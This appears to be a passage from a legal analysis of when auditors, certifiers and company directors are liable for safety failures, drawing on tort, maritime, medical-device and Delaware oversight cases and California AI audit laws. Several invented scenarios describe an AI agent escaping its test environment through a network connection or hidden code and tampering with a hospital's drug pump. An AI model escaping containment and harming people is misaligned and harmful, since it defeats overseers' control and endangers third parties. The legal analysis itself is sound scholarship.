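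Insurers objected that the ruling penalized them for inspecting building sites, because an insurer that sent an engineer could be sued over every hazard the engineer missed, while one that never visited would owe the workers nothing. Legislatures in many states accepted this argument. Illinois extended the employer's immunity from workers' negligence suits to the employer's insurer, and to safety-service firms wholly owned by the employer, insurer or broker. Florida's statute protects insurers and safety consultants who provide inspections as part of an employer's workers' compensation coverage.

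It is unclear whether inspections fell after Nelson or recovered after the statutes, because there seems to be no published count comparing the three periods. The statutes are therefore evidence of little more than what legislators feared.

Even if immunity did keep insurers inspecting, an AI auditor's situation differs in two ways. An insurer pays when workers get hurt, so it has a financial reason to look for hazards even if nobody can sue it for missing one. An auditor paid only a fee has no such stake. A worker who can't sue the insurer also still receives workers' compensation, whereas a stranger injured by an AI agent has no equivalent fund. If a legislature gave AI auditors the same immunity, it would remove one source of compensation without replacing it.

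### Seals, ships and factories

An organisation that endorses a product can owe a duty to people who trust the endorsement. In March 1966, a Californian named Hanberry bought a pair of shoes bearing the seal of *Good Housekeeping* magazine. The magazine told readers it satisfied itself that the products advertised in it were "good ones". Hanberry wore the shoes the same day, slipped on her vinyl kitchen floor and was badly hurt. She alleged that Hearst, the magazine's publisher, had either not tested the shoes or tested them carelessly.

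In *Hanberry v. Hearst Corp.* (1969), the California Court of Appeal allowed a negligent misrepresentation claim by a woman who slipped in shoes that carried Hearst's Good Housekeeping seal. The court reasoned that Hearst had lent its reputation to the shoes for its own profit, and that the seal implied an independent examination by someone with expertise. Hearst argued that calling the shoes "good ones" was just an opinion, but the court held that an endorser who claims superior knowledge can be liable for careless opinions too. It also held that the seal's promise of a refund or replacement could not limit liability for an injury.

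The judges refused to make Hearst strictly liable, though. They reasoned that Hearst had at most examined samples, so it should not be liable if the design was sound and one pair left the factory defective. An AI auditor could make a similar argument if it tested one version of a model and the company later changed it. In *Walters v. Seventeen Magazine*, a later California court made clear that a magazine does not endorse a product merely by carrying an advertisement for it, and rejected the claim against the magazine.

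Ship inspectors have fared much better in court than Hearst. Classification societies, many of them non-profit, inspect ships and decide whether they meet safety standards. An owner can hardly insure or charter out a ship without their approval.

On 20 February 1986, a crack appeared in the hull of the *Nicholas H* as it carried lead and zinc from South America to Europe. A surveyor for the Japanese classification society NKK inspected the ship off Puerto Rico and recommended permanent repairs, which would have meant unloading the cargo and dry-docking the ship. The shipowners objected, and the surveyor changed his mind and let the ship sail on 2 March with temporary repairs. The new welding cracked the next day, and a week after leaving port the ship sank with cargo worth more than $6 million. The law limited the shipowners' liability to about $500,000, so the cargo owners sued NKK for the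 rest.

In *Marc Rich & Co AG v Bishop Rock Marine Co Ltd* (1995), the House of Lords ruled by four votes to one that NKK, a ship classification society, owed the cargo owners no duty of care, even assuming that its surveyor's carelessness had sunk the ship. Lord Steyn, for the majority, gave most weight to the international rules that divide losses between shipowners and cargo owners, which both sides rely on when they buy insurance. If NKK had to pay, it would pass the cost to shipowners, who would lose the benefit of their limited liability.

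He also feared that classification societies would become more defensive and might refuse to inspect the ships that most needed it. NKK carried out about 14,500 surveys a year, and he expected that a duty recognized in this case would apply to all of them. But he called these policy concerns "far from decisive" by themselves.

Lord Lloyd, dissenting, complained that nobody had offered evidence about insurance costs, and doubted NKK's claim that it might not survive such lawsuits. The surveyor had no legal power to stop the ship, but Lloyd found it inconceivable that it would have sailed against the surveyor's recommendation. He thought it almost self-evident that the surveyor owed a duty to the crew, whose lives were at risk, and saw no reason to treat the cargo differently.

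An outsider injured by an AI agent looks more like the crew than the cargo owners. She has no contract with the AI company, and no international agreement divides the loss between them. In Perrett v Collins (1998), England's Court of Appeal ruled that a passenger hurt in a light aircraft could sue the inspector who had approved it as fit to fly, and declined to extend Marc Rich to his injuries. Still, the AI auditor has less influence than NKK's surveyor did, since insurers and customers don't yet refuse to deal with a company whose model an auditor hasn't approved.

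American courts protected a classification society in an even larger case. The tanker *Prestige* broke up off Spain in November 2002 and spilled about 63,000 tons of oil. Spain sued the American Bureau of Shipping (ABS), which had certified the ship, for more than $1 billion, according to gCaptain's *ABS Cleared in 'Prestige' Liability Suit* (2012). *ABS not responsible for the Prestige disaster* describes Spain's complaint that ABS had passed the tanker only six months before it broke up.

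A federal trial court in New York held in 2010 that a coastal state had no claim against a classification society working for a shipowner, even if the society had been reckless, according to Hughes Hubbard, the law firm that defended the American Bureau of Shipping (ABS) in the case. In *Reino De Espana v. Bureau of Shipping* (2012), the Second Circuit upheld the result on the narrower ground that Spain lacked enough evidence of recklessness for a trial. It did not decide whether ABS owed Spain a duty. Spain had pointed to a fax in which the ship's master warned ABS of structural problems, but this could show negligence at most, according to Block (2012), in *Legal Lookout*. The standard of liability therefore mattered, because an ignored warning from the captain would have been strong evidence of ordinary negligence.

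France's highest court reached the opposite result a month later in a case about another tanker, the *Erika*, which had polluted the coast of Brittany in 1999. The court upheld the conviction of the Italian society RINA and held it liable, along with others, for the damage.

Das v George Weston arose after the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed on 24 April 2013, killing more than 1,100 people, many of them garment workers. One of the building's factories made clothes for the Canadian retailer Loblaws, which had hired the inspection firm Bureau Veritas to audit conditions there. The "social audit" covered matters such as working hours, pay and child labour, but not the building's structure. Survivors and relatives argued that both firms should have done more to protect the workers.

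An Ontario judge dismissed the claim before trial in 2017, and the province's Court of Appeal agreed in 2018. Bangladeshi law applied, and most of the claims were filed too late under it. The judge also found that Bureau Veritas had no duty to protect the workers from a structural failure it had never undertaken to look for. The outcome is harsh for the victims, but imposing such a duty would make an auditor responsible for every hazard in a building it entered for another purpose.

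### TÜV Rheinland and the breast implants

European law required the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) to have an independent "notified body" approve its breast implants before it could sell them. PIP chose and paid the German certifier TÜV Rheinland. The certifier examined PIP's quality system, meaning its procedures for design, manufacture and final inspection, and had to check periodically that PIP was following them. TÜV Rheinland made eight visits to PIP's premises between 1998 and 2008, all of them announced, and never inspected PIP's business records or ordered an inspection of the implants.

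In 2010, French authorities discovered that PIP had been filling implants with industrial silicone. PIP went bankrupt, and many victims sought compensation from TÜV Rheinland. One of them, Elisabeth Schmitt, received her implants in Germany in December 2008 and had them removed in 2012. She claimed €40,000 from TÜV Rheinland, arguing that it could have learned from PIP's invoices and delivery notes that PIP wasn't using approved silicone.

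Two German courts rejected her claim. The appeal court thought certification was meant to satisfy the conditions for selling devices, not to protect patients. It also considered announced visits sufficient unless something looked suspicious. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then asked the EU's highest court what European law required.

The Court of Justice of the European Union, in *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017), held that notified bodies, which certify devices, had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or read business records. The law allowed them to do all of these things and gave them some discretion over when. But if a notified body had evidence that a device might break the rules, it had to take every step necessary to find out whether the certificate should stand.

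The judges disagreed with the German appeal court and said the purpose of certification was to protect patients, but they left each country to decide when a patient could claim damages. EU law requires notified bodies to carry liability insurance, but the judges did not accept that this alone gave patients a right to compensation.

French courts had already begun to disagree with one another. In 2013, the commercial court in Toulon held the certifier TÜV Rheinland liable to French victims whether or not PIP had deceived it, as the National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies* reported. An appeal court in Aix-en-Provence reversed that decision in 2015. France's highest court overturned the reversal in 2018, and in 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal found TÜV Rheinland negligent. The later French decisions relied largely on PIP's purchasing records, which showed that it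 had bought too little approved gel for the number of implants it was selling.

In Germany, Schmitt lost again in June 2017. The Federal Court of Justice found nothing that should have made TÜV Rheinland suspicious, so the certifier had not breached its duty. In 2020, the same court allowed a public health insurer to pursue a claim over other women's implants. It accepted that the rules on notified bodies protect patients and that a careless certifier can owe them damages, and it sent the case back to a lower court to examine what TÜV Rheinland had done. German and French law are now closer on whether a patient can sue, but in practice they differed more over how thoroughly the certifier had to investigate.

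The EU ruling gives certifiers a reason not to examine manufacturers' records, since TÜV Rheinland never opened the records that would have exposed PIP. EU legislators addressed part of this problem in the 2017 medical device rules, which require notified bodies to visit each manufacturer unannounced at least once every five years. A specific duty like this is much easier to enforce than a general duty to be alert, because a court only has to ask whether the visit took place.

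### TÜV SÜD and the Brumadinho dam

Another German certifier, TÜV SÜD, faces claims over a mining-waste dam near Brumadinho, Brazil. In September 2018, its Brazilian subsidiary, working for the mine's owner, Vale, declared the dam stable. The dam collapsed on 25 January 2019 and killed about 270 people.

TÜV SÜD's engineers, unlike TÜV Rheinland's, had seen the warning signs. A dam's safety factor is the ratio of its strength to the load on it, and the dam fails when that ratio drops below 1. The subsidiary had calculated 1.09 for the type of failure that later occurred, below the 1.3 that specialists had recommended. In May 2018, one engineer wrote to colleagues that the dam probably wouldn't pass and that Vale would press them to sign anyway. If a court accepts this evidence, the case is about what the inspectors did with their results more than whether they inspected the dam carefully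 enough.

In January 2020, Brazilian prosecutors charged 16 people, five of them from TÜV SÜD, with homicide over the Brumadinho dam collapse. They also charged Vale and TÜV SÜD with environmental crimes. A court in Munich, where TÜV SÜD has its headquarters, began hearing a civil claim by the municipality of Brumadinho and a victim's relatives in September 2021. More than a thousand other people have also brought claims in Germany. The claimants rely on Brazilian environmental law, which can make even an indirect polluter pay without proof of fault. TÜV SÜD denies that it is legally responsible, and the Munich court had not ruled on its liability as of early 2025.

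### An AI agent that escapes

No court appears to have ruled on whether an AI safety auditor owes a duty to an injured outsider. In 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues found little if any case law even for the companies that build general-purpose models. The following example applies existing law to invented facts, and a court might decide it differently.

An AI company hires an auditor to check the controls that confine its agents to a closed test environment. The auditor reports that the controls work. Three months later, an agent gets out, breaks into a hospital's network and changes the settings on a drug pump. A patient receives an overdose and suffers permanent injury. She sues the auditor under section 324A.

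The patient would first have to show that the auditor should have recognised that its work was necessary to protect other people. That seems easy, since the main reason to confine an AI agent is to protect everyone outside. The rule applies whether or not the auditor charged a fee, so a non-profit evaluator such as METR has no special protection. The patient's injury counts as physical harm. The hospital's lost income from cancelled appointments probably does not, and courts might disagree about wiped data.

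On the first route, the patient must prove that the careless audit made an escape more likely than no audit would have. If the company would have run the agent anyway, the auditor only failed to reduce an existing danger. The patient would have a better case if the auditor had disabled a safeguard during its tests and forgotten to switch it back on.

The second route depends on which state's law applies. If the company owes outsiders a duty to take reasonable care in confining its agents, and has given the auditor part of the job of checking, this route may be open to the patient in a state where the auditor need only take on part of the duty. Some states instead require the auditor's work to replace the company's own checks. The patient would probably lose there if the auditor was working under the White House Accord, because its work would only add to those checks.

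The patient's best route is probably the third, reliance. Emails might show that the company cancelled its own escape tests, or gave the agent more freedom, because the auditor had approved the controls. The patient could use the company's reliance even though she had never heard of the audit. If the company filed the report and changed nothing, this route also fails.

She would still need to prove that the auditor was careless and that a careful audit would have prevented her injury. If the auditor had seen logs of an agent repeatedly trying to reach an outside server and asked no questions, carelessness would be fairly easy to show.

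Suppose the contract and the report both state that the auditor tested only whether one version of the agent could escape through the network connection, and did not examine the files employees copy out of the test environment. The agent then escapes by hiding code in one of those files. The company never gave the auditor the job of checking files, so the second route fails for much the same reason as the claim against Bureau Veritas. The third route also fails, because the company couldn't reasonably have relied on the report about that danger.

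The narrow scope would not protect the auditor if the same version of the agent had escaped through the network connection. It might also fail to protect an auditor who let the company announce that an independent expert had found its containment "safe". Hearst's liability came from what it told the public through its seal, and a hospital that connected its systems to the company's agents because of that announcement could argue that it had been misled in the same way. An auditor who wants a narrow scope to limit their liability therefore has to control how the company describes the results.

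## What courts require of outside directors

The injured patient would probably find the AI company's directors even harder to sue than its auditor. People outside the company can usually hold a director personally liable only for wrongdoing that the director took part in. Most claims against outside directors therefore come from shareholders, who argue that the board's neglect cost the company money. Those claims are hard to win under Delaware law because shareholders must show that the directors acted in bad faith.

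### The oversight duty

The duty takes its name from Caremark International, a health-care company that paid about $250 million in fines and reimbursements over payments to doctors who referred patients to it. Shareholders sued the directors for failing to prevent this. In 1996, Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears disputes about companies, approved a settlement that cost the directors nothing. But Chancellor William Allen wrote in his opinion that directors must try in good faith to ensure that information about lawbreaking reaches them. An older Delaware decision had suggested that a board could wait to look for lawbreaking until something made it suspicious.

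Delaware's Supreme Court adopted Allen's approach in Stone v. Ritter (2006). AmSouth, a bank, had paid $50 million in fines and penalties because its staff failed to report suspicious transactions. The shareholders who sued the directors lost because the bank had a compliance department that reported to the board, and the staff's failure did not prove that the directors had neglected their own duties.

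Under Stone, directors can breach the duty by completely failing to set up a system that brings them information, or by having such a system and consciously ignoring the information. In both cases, they must have known that they were not doing their job, so a director who tries but does it badly is not liable.

The court treated these failures as breaches of loyalty instead of breaches of care. The corporate lawyer Patrick Meson explains that the classification matters because exculpation covers carelessness but not disloyalty. Without it, most oversight claims for damages would fail.

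Shareholders also face a procedural obstacle, because the claim belongs to the company and its board normally decides whether to sue. To take over the claim, shareholders generally have to state specific facts showing that at least half of the directors could not judge the matter impartially, for example because those directors would probably be liable themselves. Shareholders have to do this before they can question anyone under oath, so a case can depend on the minutes and other board records they obtain through their right to inspect the company's books.

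### What the minutes showed

Blue Bell, a Texas ice-cream maker, had a listeria outbreak in 2015. Three customers died, and the company recalled all its products and laid off more than a third of its workforce. Mondaq reports allegations that inspections had found increasingly serious problems before the outbreak, yet there was no record that the board discussed them.

In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court revived a shareholders' suit against directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream company, after a lower court had dismissed it. According to Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019), the judges reasoned that a board may be acting in bad faith if it makes no effort to inform itself about a central legal risk, such as food safety at an ice-cream company. Blue Bell's board had no food safety committee,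 no schedule for discussing the subject and no rule requiring managers to report on it. Managers gave the board favourable information and left out the alarming reports.

A bad-faith standard can give directors a reason to stay ignorant, as the first section explained, but Marchand weakens that reason. Directors can't defend themselves by saying they knew nothing about the company's most important safety risk if they never arranged to find out.

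Boeing's board made a similar mistake with aircraft. When it approved the 737 MAX in August 2011, no director asked whether fitting larger engines to an old design was safe, according to three people who were there. Employees could take safety concerns to an internal review body, but it had no channel to the board. On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed, killing all 189 people on board. Its flight software had repeatedly pushed the nose down, relying on a single sensor that was prone to failure. The American aviation regulator estimated that the existing fleet would have a fatal crash every two to three years if Boeing didn't correct the software. Boeing's own analysis supported this estimate, but its chief executive kept telling the board that the plane was safe.

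The directors held their first call about the crash 25 days after it happened. Attendance was optional and nobody kept minutes. In December, the board set aside five minutes for a legal memo that covered the crash among other matters. In February 2019, it formally decided to delay any investigation until regulators had finished theirs or until the board thought one appropriate. Two weeks later, a second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people. At its April meeting, the board discussed the plane for more than two hours.

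Zurn (2021) allowed shareholders to pursue both kinds of oversight claim in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*. Boeing argued that its board had monitored safety by following the regulator's review of the plane. She replied that the directors had followed the review to predict production dates and revenue, and that complying with regulations doesn't show that a board has its own system for monitoring safety. A court could give the same answer to an AI company's board that pointed to an auditor's approval but had never discussed the risks the auditor was checking.

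Zurn also found evidence that directors knew they were falling short. Five days after the second crash, Arthur Collins, a director, proposed spending a whole board meeting on quality. He reminded David Calhoun, the lead director, that meetings began with product safety at another company where both had been directors. Calhoun later claimed publicly that the board had met "very, very quickly" after the first crash and had considered grounding the planes. The shareholders alleged that he knew this was false.

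It is uncomfortable that Collins's email helped the people suing his board, since he was pressing for more oversight. A cautious lawyer might advise the next director in his position to raise such concerns by phone rather than in writing.

The ruling gives boards a reason to keep thorough minutes, though. Weil's *Boeing Decision Underscores Need for Board Oversight* (2021) pointed out that Zurn was willing to infer that facts helpful to the board did not exist if they were missing from the documents. Good minutes don't guarantee good oversight, but Zurn at least was not persuaded by slides that called safety an "enduring value". Shareholders may now find it harder to obtain emails like Collins's before suing, because Delaware amended its law in 2025 to limit most inspections to formal board records.

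Zurn ruled only on whether the case could continue and did not find any director liable. Boeing's directors settled for $237.5 million, JD Supra reported, and insurers paid.

### Lawbreaking and business risk

After Citigroup lost billions of dollars on risky mortgages, its shareholders brought an oversight claim, arguing that the directors had ignored obvious signs of trouble in the housing market. Chancellor William Chandler dismissed the claim in 2009. He distinguished failing to prevent illegal conduct from failing to recognise how much risk the company was taking. Companies make money by taking risks, and a judge who knows how a risk turned out is badly placed to say whether it was reasonable to take. Chandler didn't rule out claims over business risk, but he made them very hard to bring.

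Lawbreaking is different because Delaware allows companies to pursue only lawful business. A board may choose a dangerous investment because the likely profit is high, but it may not choose to break a safety law for profit, even if the profit would exceed the fine. Blue Bell and Boeing were subject to binding rules on food and aircraft safety, which helps explain why the claims against them survived. Later courts applied Marchand to a drug company that broke federal rules and to a car-parts company with poor financial reporting, according to Sidley's *Delaware Chancery Court Affirms Importance of Director Oversight*.

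The cybersecurity cases matter most for AI because they concern serious technical risks that the law regulated only loosely. In 2021, the Court of Chancery dismissed a claim that shareholders of the hotel group Marriott had brought against its directors after hackers stole guests' data. The judge accepted that cybersecurity was vital to the company, but the hackers had broken the law, and the shareholders had not shown that the directors knowingly let Marriott itself break the law.

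The facts in the SolarWinds case were worse for the board. Russian hackers had hidden malicious code in an update to the company's software, which as many as 18,000 customers installed. A board committee had received one briefing on cybersecurity and had not reported it to the other directors, and the full board allegedly did not discuss the subject for about two years. Vice Chancellor Sam Glasscock dismissed the shareholders' suit in 2022. He considered the reporting system poor but distinguished that from making no attempt to have one. The shareholders also cited guidance from the SEC and the New York Stock Exchange, but Glasscock found that it did not legally require any particular security measures.

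Marriott and SolarWinds were victims of cyberattacks. If an AI company's agents attacked someone else's network, shareholders could argue that the company itself had broken the law. That argument is uncertain because hacking offences usually require intent, and the company might have intended only to run a test. A state AI statute with specific safety duties would give shareholders a clearer violation to rely on.

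### What protects a director with little time

Under the business judgment rule, courts presume that directors made their decisions on an informed basis, in good faith and for the company's benefit, and will not overturn a decision merely because it was unwise. Boeing's shareholders objected that the board let the chief executive retire with valuable shares after the two 737 MAX crashes. Vice Chancellor Zurn dismissed that claim because the directors could reasonably have wanted a quiet departure during a crisis.

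The presumption fails if directors were grossly negligent in informing themselves. In Smith v. Van Gorkom (1985), the board of Trans Union approved the company's sale after a two-hour meeting. The directors relied on a 20-minute talk by the chairman and had not read the agreement. Delaware's Supreme Court held them liable even though the price was well above the market value of the shares, and the case settled for $23.5 million.

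The decision alarmed directors and their insurers. In 1986, Delaware's legislature added section 102(b)(7) to its company law, which lets a charter include the exculpation described earlier. A director who repeated the Trans Union directors' mistake at a company with such a provision would owe no damages. The provision does not cover improper personal benefits, and a court can still order directors to do something. Oversight claims require bad faith anyway, and exculpation removes the lesser claim for careless oversight that shareholders might otherwise have brought.

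Section 141(e) protects directors who rely in good faith on company records, managers, or outside experts. The director must reasonably believe that the subject is within the expert's competence, and the company must have chosen the expert with reasonable care. A director with no technical training may generally rely on an auditor's report that containment works.

The condition that experts be chosen carefully could cause problems in AI safety, because AI auditing has no equivalent of an accountant's licence and companies such as OpenAI pick their own evaluators. A director who knew that managers had selected an auditor for being undemanding would have a weak claim to protection. The section also doesn't protect a director who ignores an expert's bad news, because that director isn't relying on the expert.

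A board also can't easily tell when it has done enough. Akin's *Does AI Care About Caremark?* (2026) notes that securities rules tell public companies how to set up an audit committee, which gives directors some confidence that a court won't call their system an utter failure. AI has no such baseline. Surveys in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Boards Need to Step Up on AI* found that 26% of boards discussed AI at every meeting and 27% had added it to a committee's charter. Most of those companies presumably use AI without building it, so the figures are weak evidence about developers' boards. A court would probably treat model safety as mission-critical for a developer, and a developer's board that never scheduled a discussion of it would resemble Blue Bell's.

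### When directors must prove they investigated

If a company sells securities to the public, section 11 of the Securities Act makes its directors, like its auditors, liable for a material error in the registration statement unless they prove that they investigated reasonably and had reasonable grounds to believe the statement was true. An outside director doesn't have to investigate the parts that an expert, such as an auditor, has certified, but must have had no reasonable ground to believe they were false.

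The leading case, Escott v. BarChris (1968), involved a builder of bowling alleys that sold bonds in 1961 and went bankrupt the next year. One outside director, a banker named Auslander, had joined about a month before the sale. He had asked other banks about the company's reputation and accepted its officers' assurances that everything was in order. The court held that he could rely on the auditor for the certified accounts. It held him liable for everything else because he had checked nothing himself, and it did not accept being new and busy as an excuse.

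Audited accounts don't always protect a director from liability. WorldCom, a telephone company, collapsed in 2002 after its managers hid billions of dollars in expenses. Its former chairman, Bert Roberts, argued that he was entitled to rely on the auditors. In 2005, Judge Denise Cote refused to dismiss the claim against him before trial, because red flags can make it unreasonable to rely on audited figures.

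A director's liability under section 11 would depend partly on whether a court accepted an AI safety auditor as an expert. If it did, and the auditor had consented to the use of its report, the directors could rely on the report unless they had reason to doubt it. Otherwise, they would have to investigate the safety claims themselves, with no settled method for doing so. Unlike auditors, outside directors who did not know that a statement was false also benefit from proportionate liability.

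Section 11 gives directors an incentive to ask questions, since their defence depends on the record of what they asked. But it covers only what the company tells investors in one document. A company can comply by disclosing that its containment is unreliable, without fixing it.

### Australia's negligence standard

Australia requires directors to use the care and diligence of a reasonable person in their position. The regulator, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), can sue them without proving bad faith. In ASIC v Healey (2011), the directors of the Centro property group had approved accounts that listed about A$2 billion of short-term debts as long-term. Staff had prepared the accounts, and the auditor, PricewaterhouseCoopers, had missed the error. Justice John Middleton still found that the directors had breached their duty, because they knew about the debts and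 should have read the accounts carefully enough to notice the error. He did not fine the non-executive directors.

ASIC later tried to apply the duty to non-financial risk when it sued former directors and executives of Star Entertainment, a casino company, over the risk that criminals were laundering money through its business. The Australian Institute of Company Directors' *Federal Court Star Entertainment judgment* (2026) describes the case as the first against a board for poor oversight of this kind of risk.

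On 5 March 2026, Justice Michael Lee cleared all seven of The Star's non-executive directors. Hanrahan (2026) explains in *ASIC and The Star* that ASIC had to prove that a reasonable director who knew what these directors knew would have taken the particular steps it listed, and it did not. Directors may rely on managers to bring them problems unless they have reason to distrust those managers. Lee rejected the directors' argument that nobody could absorb everything in their board papers, because a board controls the information it receives and can insist on papers it can digest.

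Lee saw no sign of directors "actively pressing management with difficult questions", but the directors still won. Even a negligence standard can therefore leave passive directors unpunished when managers keep the worst facts from them.

The court found against the executives who had those facts. Star's former chief executive, Matthias Bekier, breached his duty partly by failing to deal properly with a report from the accounting firm KPMG that found deficiencies in the casino's controls against money laundering, according to ASIC's *Federal Court finds two Star Entertainment senior executives breached duties*. The former general counsel, Paula Martin, failed to inform the board properly about the risks. *ASIC v Bekier* (Halstead, Brolsma and colleagues, 2026) reported that in June the court fined Bekier A$700,000 and banned him from managing companies for six years, and fined Martin A$400,000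 and banned her for seven. ASIC did not appeal the decision on the non-executives.

### OpenAI's committee and Anthropic's trust

OpenAI created its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, with Sam Altman as a member. Altman left the committee that September, when OpenAI made it independent under Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, and gave it the power to delay a model's release.

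In October 2025, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation controlled by a non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of Delaware and California agreed not to oppose the change after OpenAI made several commitments. The committee would belong to the foundation and could require safety measures, including stopping a release. Kolter would sit on the foundation's board but only observe meetings of the corporation's board. On questions of safety and security, the corporation's directors would have to consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

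The committee is more powerful than the one the White House Accord describes, but shareholders may have trouble suing its members. Someone who sits only on the foundation's board is not a director of the shareholders' company. The attorneys general are better placed to act, because they supervise charities and obtained the undertakings.

Anthropic, also a public benefit corporation, has a Long-Term Benefit Trust whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and can elect some of its directors. This power grew in stages to cover a majority of the board. The trustees influence safety mainly by electing directors and do not approve individual models. They are not directors, so the Caremark duty does not apply to them, although it does apply to the directors they elect. The company can enforce the trust agreement, as can shareholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough.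 A sufficiently large majority of shareholders can change the arrangement without the trustees' consent.

Directors of a Delaware public benefit corporation must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its charter. A hospital that loses its network to an AI agent is plainly affected, but under the statute the directors owe it no duty on account of its interest, so it cannot sue them for balancing these interests badly.

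Only shareholders can sue the directors of a public benefit corporation over how they balanced competing interests. Together they must hold at least 2% of the shares or, if the company is listed, shares worth $2 million if that is less. In an unlisted company worth $500 billion, 2% is $10 billion. The threshold applies to claims about balancing, so a shareholder with a smaller stake could probably still bring an ordinary oversight claim. A balancing decision satisfies the directors' duty if it was informed and disinterested and a person of sound judgment could have approved it. The public benefit form therefore gives directors more freedom to delay a dangerous model, but very few people can sue them for releasing it.

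### A report that nobody acts on

Suppose an AI company's safety committee consists of three of the board's nine directors. In January, an external auditor tells the committee that an agent can leave its closed test environment through a network connection, and that engineers have not fixed the problem. The committee does nothing for two quarters. In August, an agent escapes through that connection and shuts down a hospital, and the incident costs the company $300 million. Shareholders sue the committee's members on the company's behalf for damages.

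The case could fail immediately if only those three directors saw the report. The other six could probably judge impartially whether the company should sue, so the shareholders could not take over the claim. Keeping an alarming report inside a small committee therefore protects the whole board, which gives directors an unfortunate incentive to do so. The rest of this example assumes that all nine directors received the report.

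The shareholders' better claim is that the directors consciously ignored the warning. The strength of that claim depends on why no one acted on the warning and whether the law required a repair. It would be harder to argue that the board had no reporting system, because it had a committee and an auditor, and the warning reached the board through that system.

| What the minutes show | Only the Accord called for a repair | A statute required a repair |
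|---|---|---|
| The report arrived and nobody discussed it | Uncertain, since courts have been reluctant to extend the duty to risks the law doesn't regulate | Strong claim of bad faith if the directors knew of the requirement |
| The board asked for a repair, and managers falsely reported that they had made it | Probably no liability | Probably no liability unless something gave the directors reason to doubt the managers |
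| The board postponed the repair because it would delay a profitable launch | Probably a protected business judgment | Strong claim of bad faith, because the directors chose to break the law |

The business judgment rule protects directors who deliberately decide to wait, but not those who never consider the matter. In the second row, section 141(e) also protects the directors because they relied on managers' reports. It would not protect them in the first row, where they disregarded the expert.

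The usual exculpation clause in a company's charter protects directors from paying damages if they were merely careless. If they skimmed the report and missed the paragraph about the network connection, they would owe none of the $300 million, even if a court called that gross negligence. The clause would not protect them if they understood the paragraph and consciously disregarded their duty.

In Australia, ASIC could ask whether a reasonable committee member would have demanded a repair within six months, and one probably would have. Unlike Star's directors, these directors had the finding in front of them. ASIC would not need to show that they realised they were neglecting their duty, but it would have to name the steps they should have taken.

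Suppose the company had also sold shares to the public in May, using a registration statement that called its containment secure. Buyers could sue under section 11 if that description was material. The directors could hardly prove they had reasonable grounds to believe it, because they had held a contrary report since January.

The hospital gets nothing from the shareholders' suit and can't sue under the Accord. A statute could help by giving the hospital a right to sue or by letting a regulator impose penalties, but many statutes provide only for penalties.

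The Accord still has some indirect legal effect. A company that has signed it will struggle to argue that its directors did not consider containment important, and the reports the Accord calls for become evidence of what they knew. If the company announced in June that it was complying, investors might also be able to sue over a false statement. But as long as the Accord is the only rule requiring a repair, the directors can argue, as SolarWinds' directors did, that they managed a business risk badly but broke no law.

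## What AI laws and proposals say about overseers' liability

California became the first American state to regulate who may audit AI systems when Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws, AB 1405 and SB 813, on 9 September 2026. AB 1405 requires auditors to register with the state. SB 813 lets the state designate some of them as "independent verification organizations", a voluntary credential for auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Both laws set rules for auditors' conduct, but neither specifies when a careless auditor must compensate anyone.

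### What California requires of auditors

From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering. The enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) defines such an audit as one of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. Another California law, SB 53, already requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so an auditor who checks whether OpenAI follows its framework would probably have to register. An evaluator who tests whether a model can help design a pathogen might not have to, because that test examines the model rather than the company's controls. An audit of controls that only the White House Accord calls for could also fall outside the definition.

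Registration is easy. Auditors list their certifications, describe their services in up to 500 words and file a standard operating procedure that names the standards they use. They don't have to pass an examination, but the people assigned to an audit must together have the skills it requires.

The independence rules are stricter. An auditor can't take an audit if it has a financial, business or employment interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its judgment, although a reasonable fee doesn't count. It also can't assess its own work. If Goodfire helped OpenAI debug a training run, for instance, it couldn't later conduct a covered audit of that work. And it can't assign anyone to the audit who was an employee of the company within the previous 12 months and had material responsibility for the subject of the audit in that role during that time.

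An earlier version of AB 1405 also barred auditors from taking a job with a company they had audited for 12 months after the audit. The final law only bars individuals from seeking or accepting such a job while they are working on the audit, so they could apply as soon as it ends.

After each audit, the auditor must give the company a report that describes any deficiencies and, where appropriate, how to fix them. The report must also disclose any important gaps in the auditor's access and anything within the audit's scope that the auditor did not assess. The auditor signs a statement that the audit complied with the law. If the auditor knew the statement was false, investors who relied on it might have a claim like the one against BDO.

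The law doesn't require anyone to publish the report or send it to the state, so outsiders would struggle to argue that section 552's rule on public duties applies.

The auditor's report could matter more for directors than for the auditor. SolarWinds shareholders lost partly because they could not point to a law the company had broken. If an AI auditor tells the board that the company isn't following its own safety framework, the directors know about a possible violation of SB 53, and ignoring it would look much more like bad faith.

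Auditors must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years. An auditor worried about lawsuits may dislike keeping notes of every alarming interview for that long. But the rule also makes it risky not to ask questions, because an auditor with an almost empty file would struggle to show how it reached its conclusions.

If an auditor breaks AB 1405's rules, the state can remove it from the registry and refer it to the attorney general, after giving it notice and a chance to fix the problem or contest the removal. AB 1405 sets no fine, so the attorney general would have to seek one under another law, such as California's unfair competition statute, which allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Licensed accountants who follow their own profession's rules are exempt from some of AB 1405's requirements, and the state's accountancy board handles complaints against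 them.

Under SB 813, the agency running the credential scheme must also consider whether an applicant is free from the assessed company's control and employs people with enough technical expertise. A verifier can charge market rates, but its fee can't depend on the result. The agency must write procedures for suspending or ending a designation, taking into account problems such as conflicts of interest, poor documentation and lapses in cybersecurity.

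Neither law requires auditors to carry insurance, caps their liability or protects them from lawsuits, so ordinary law still applies. In California, an investor who relied on a careless AI audit would face the limits the state's Supreme Court set in Bily, while an injured patient could try to sue under section 324A.

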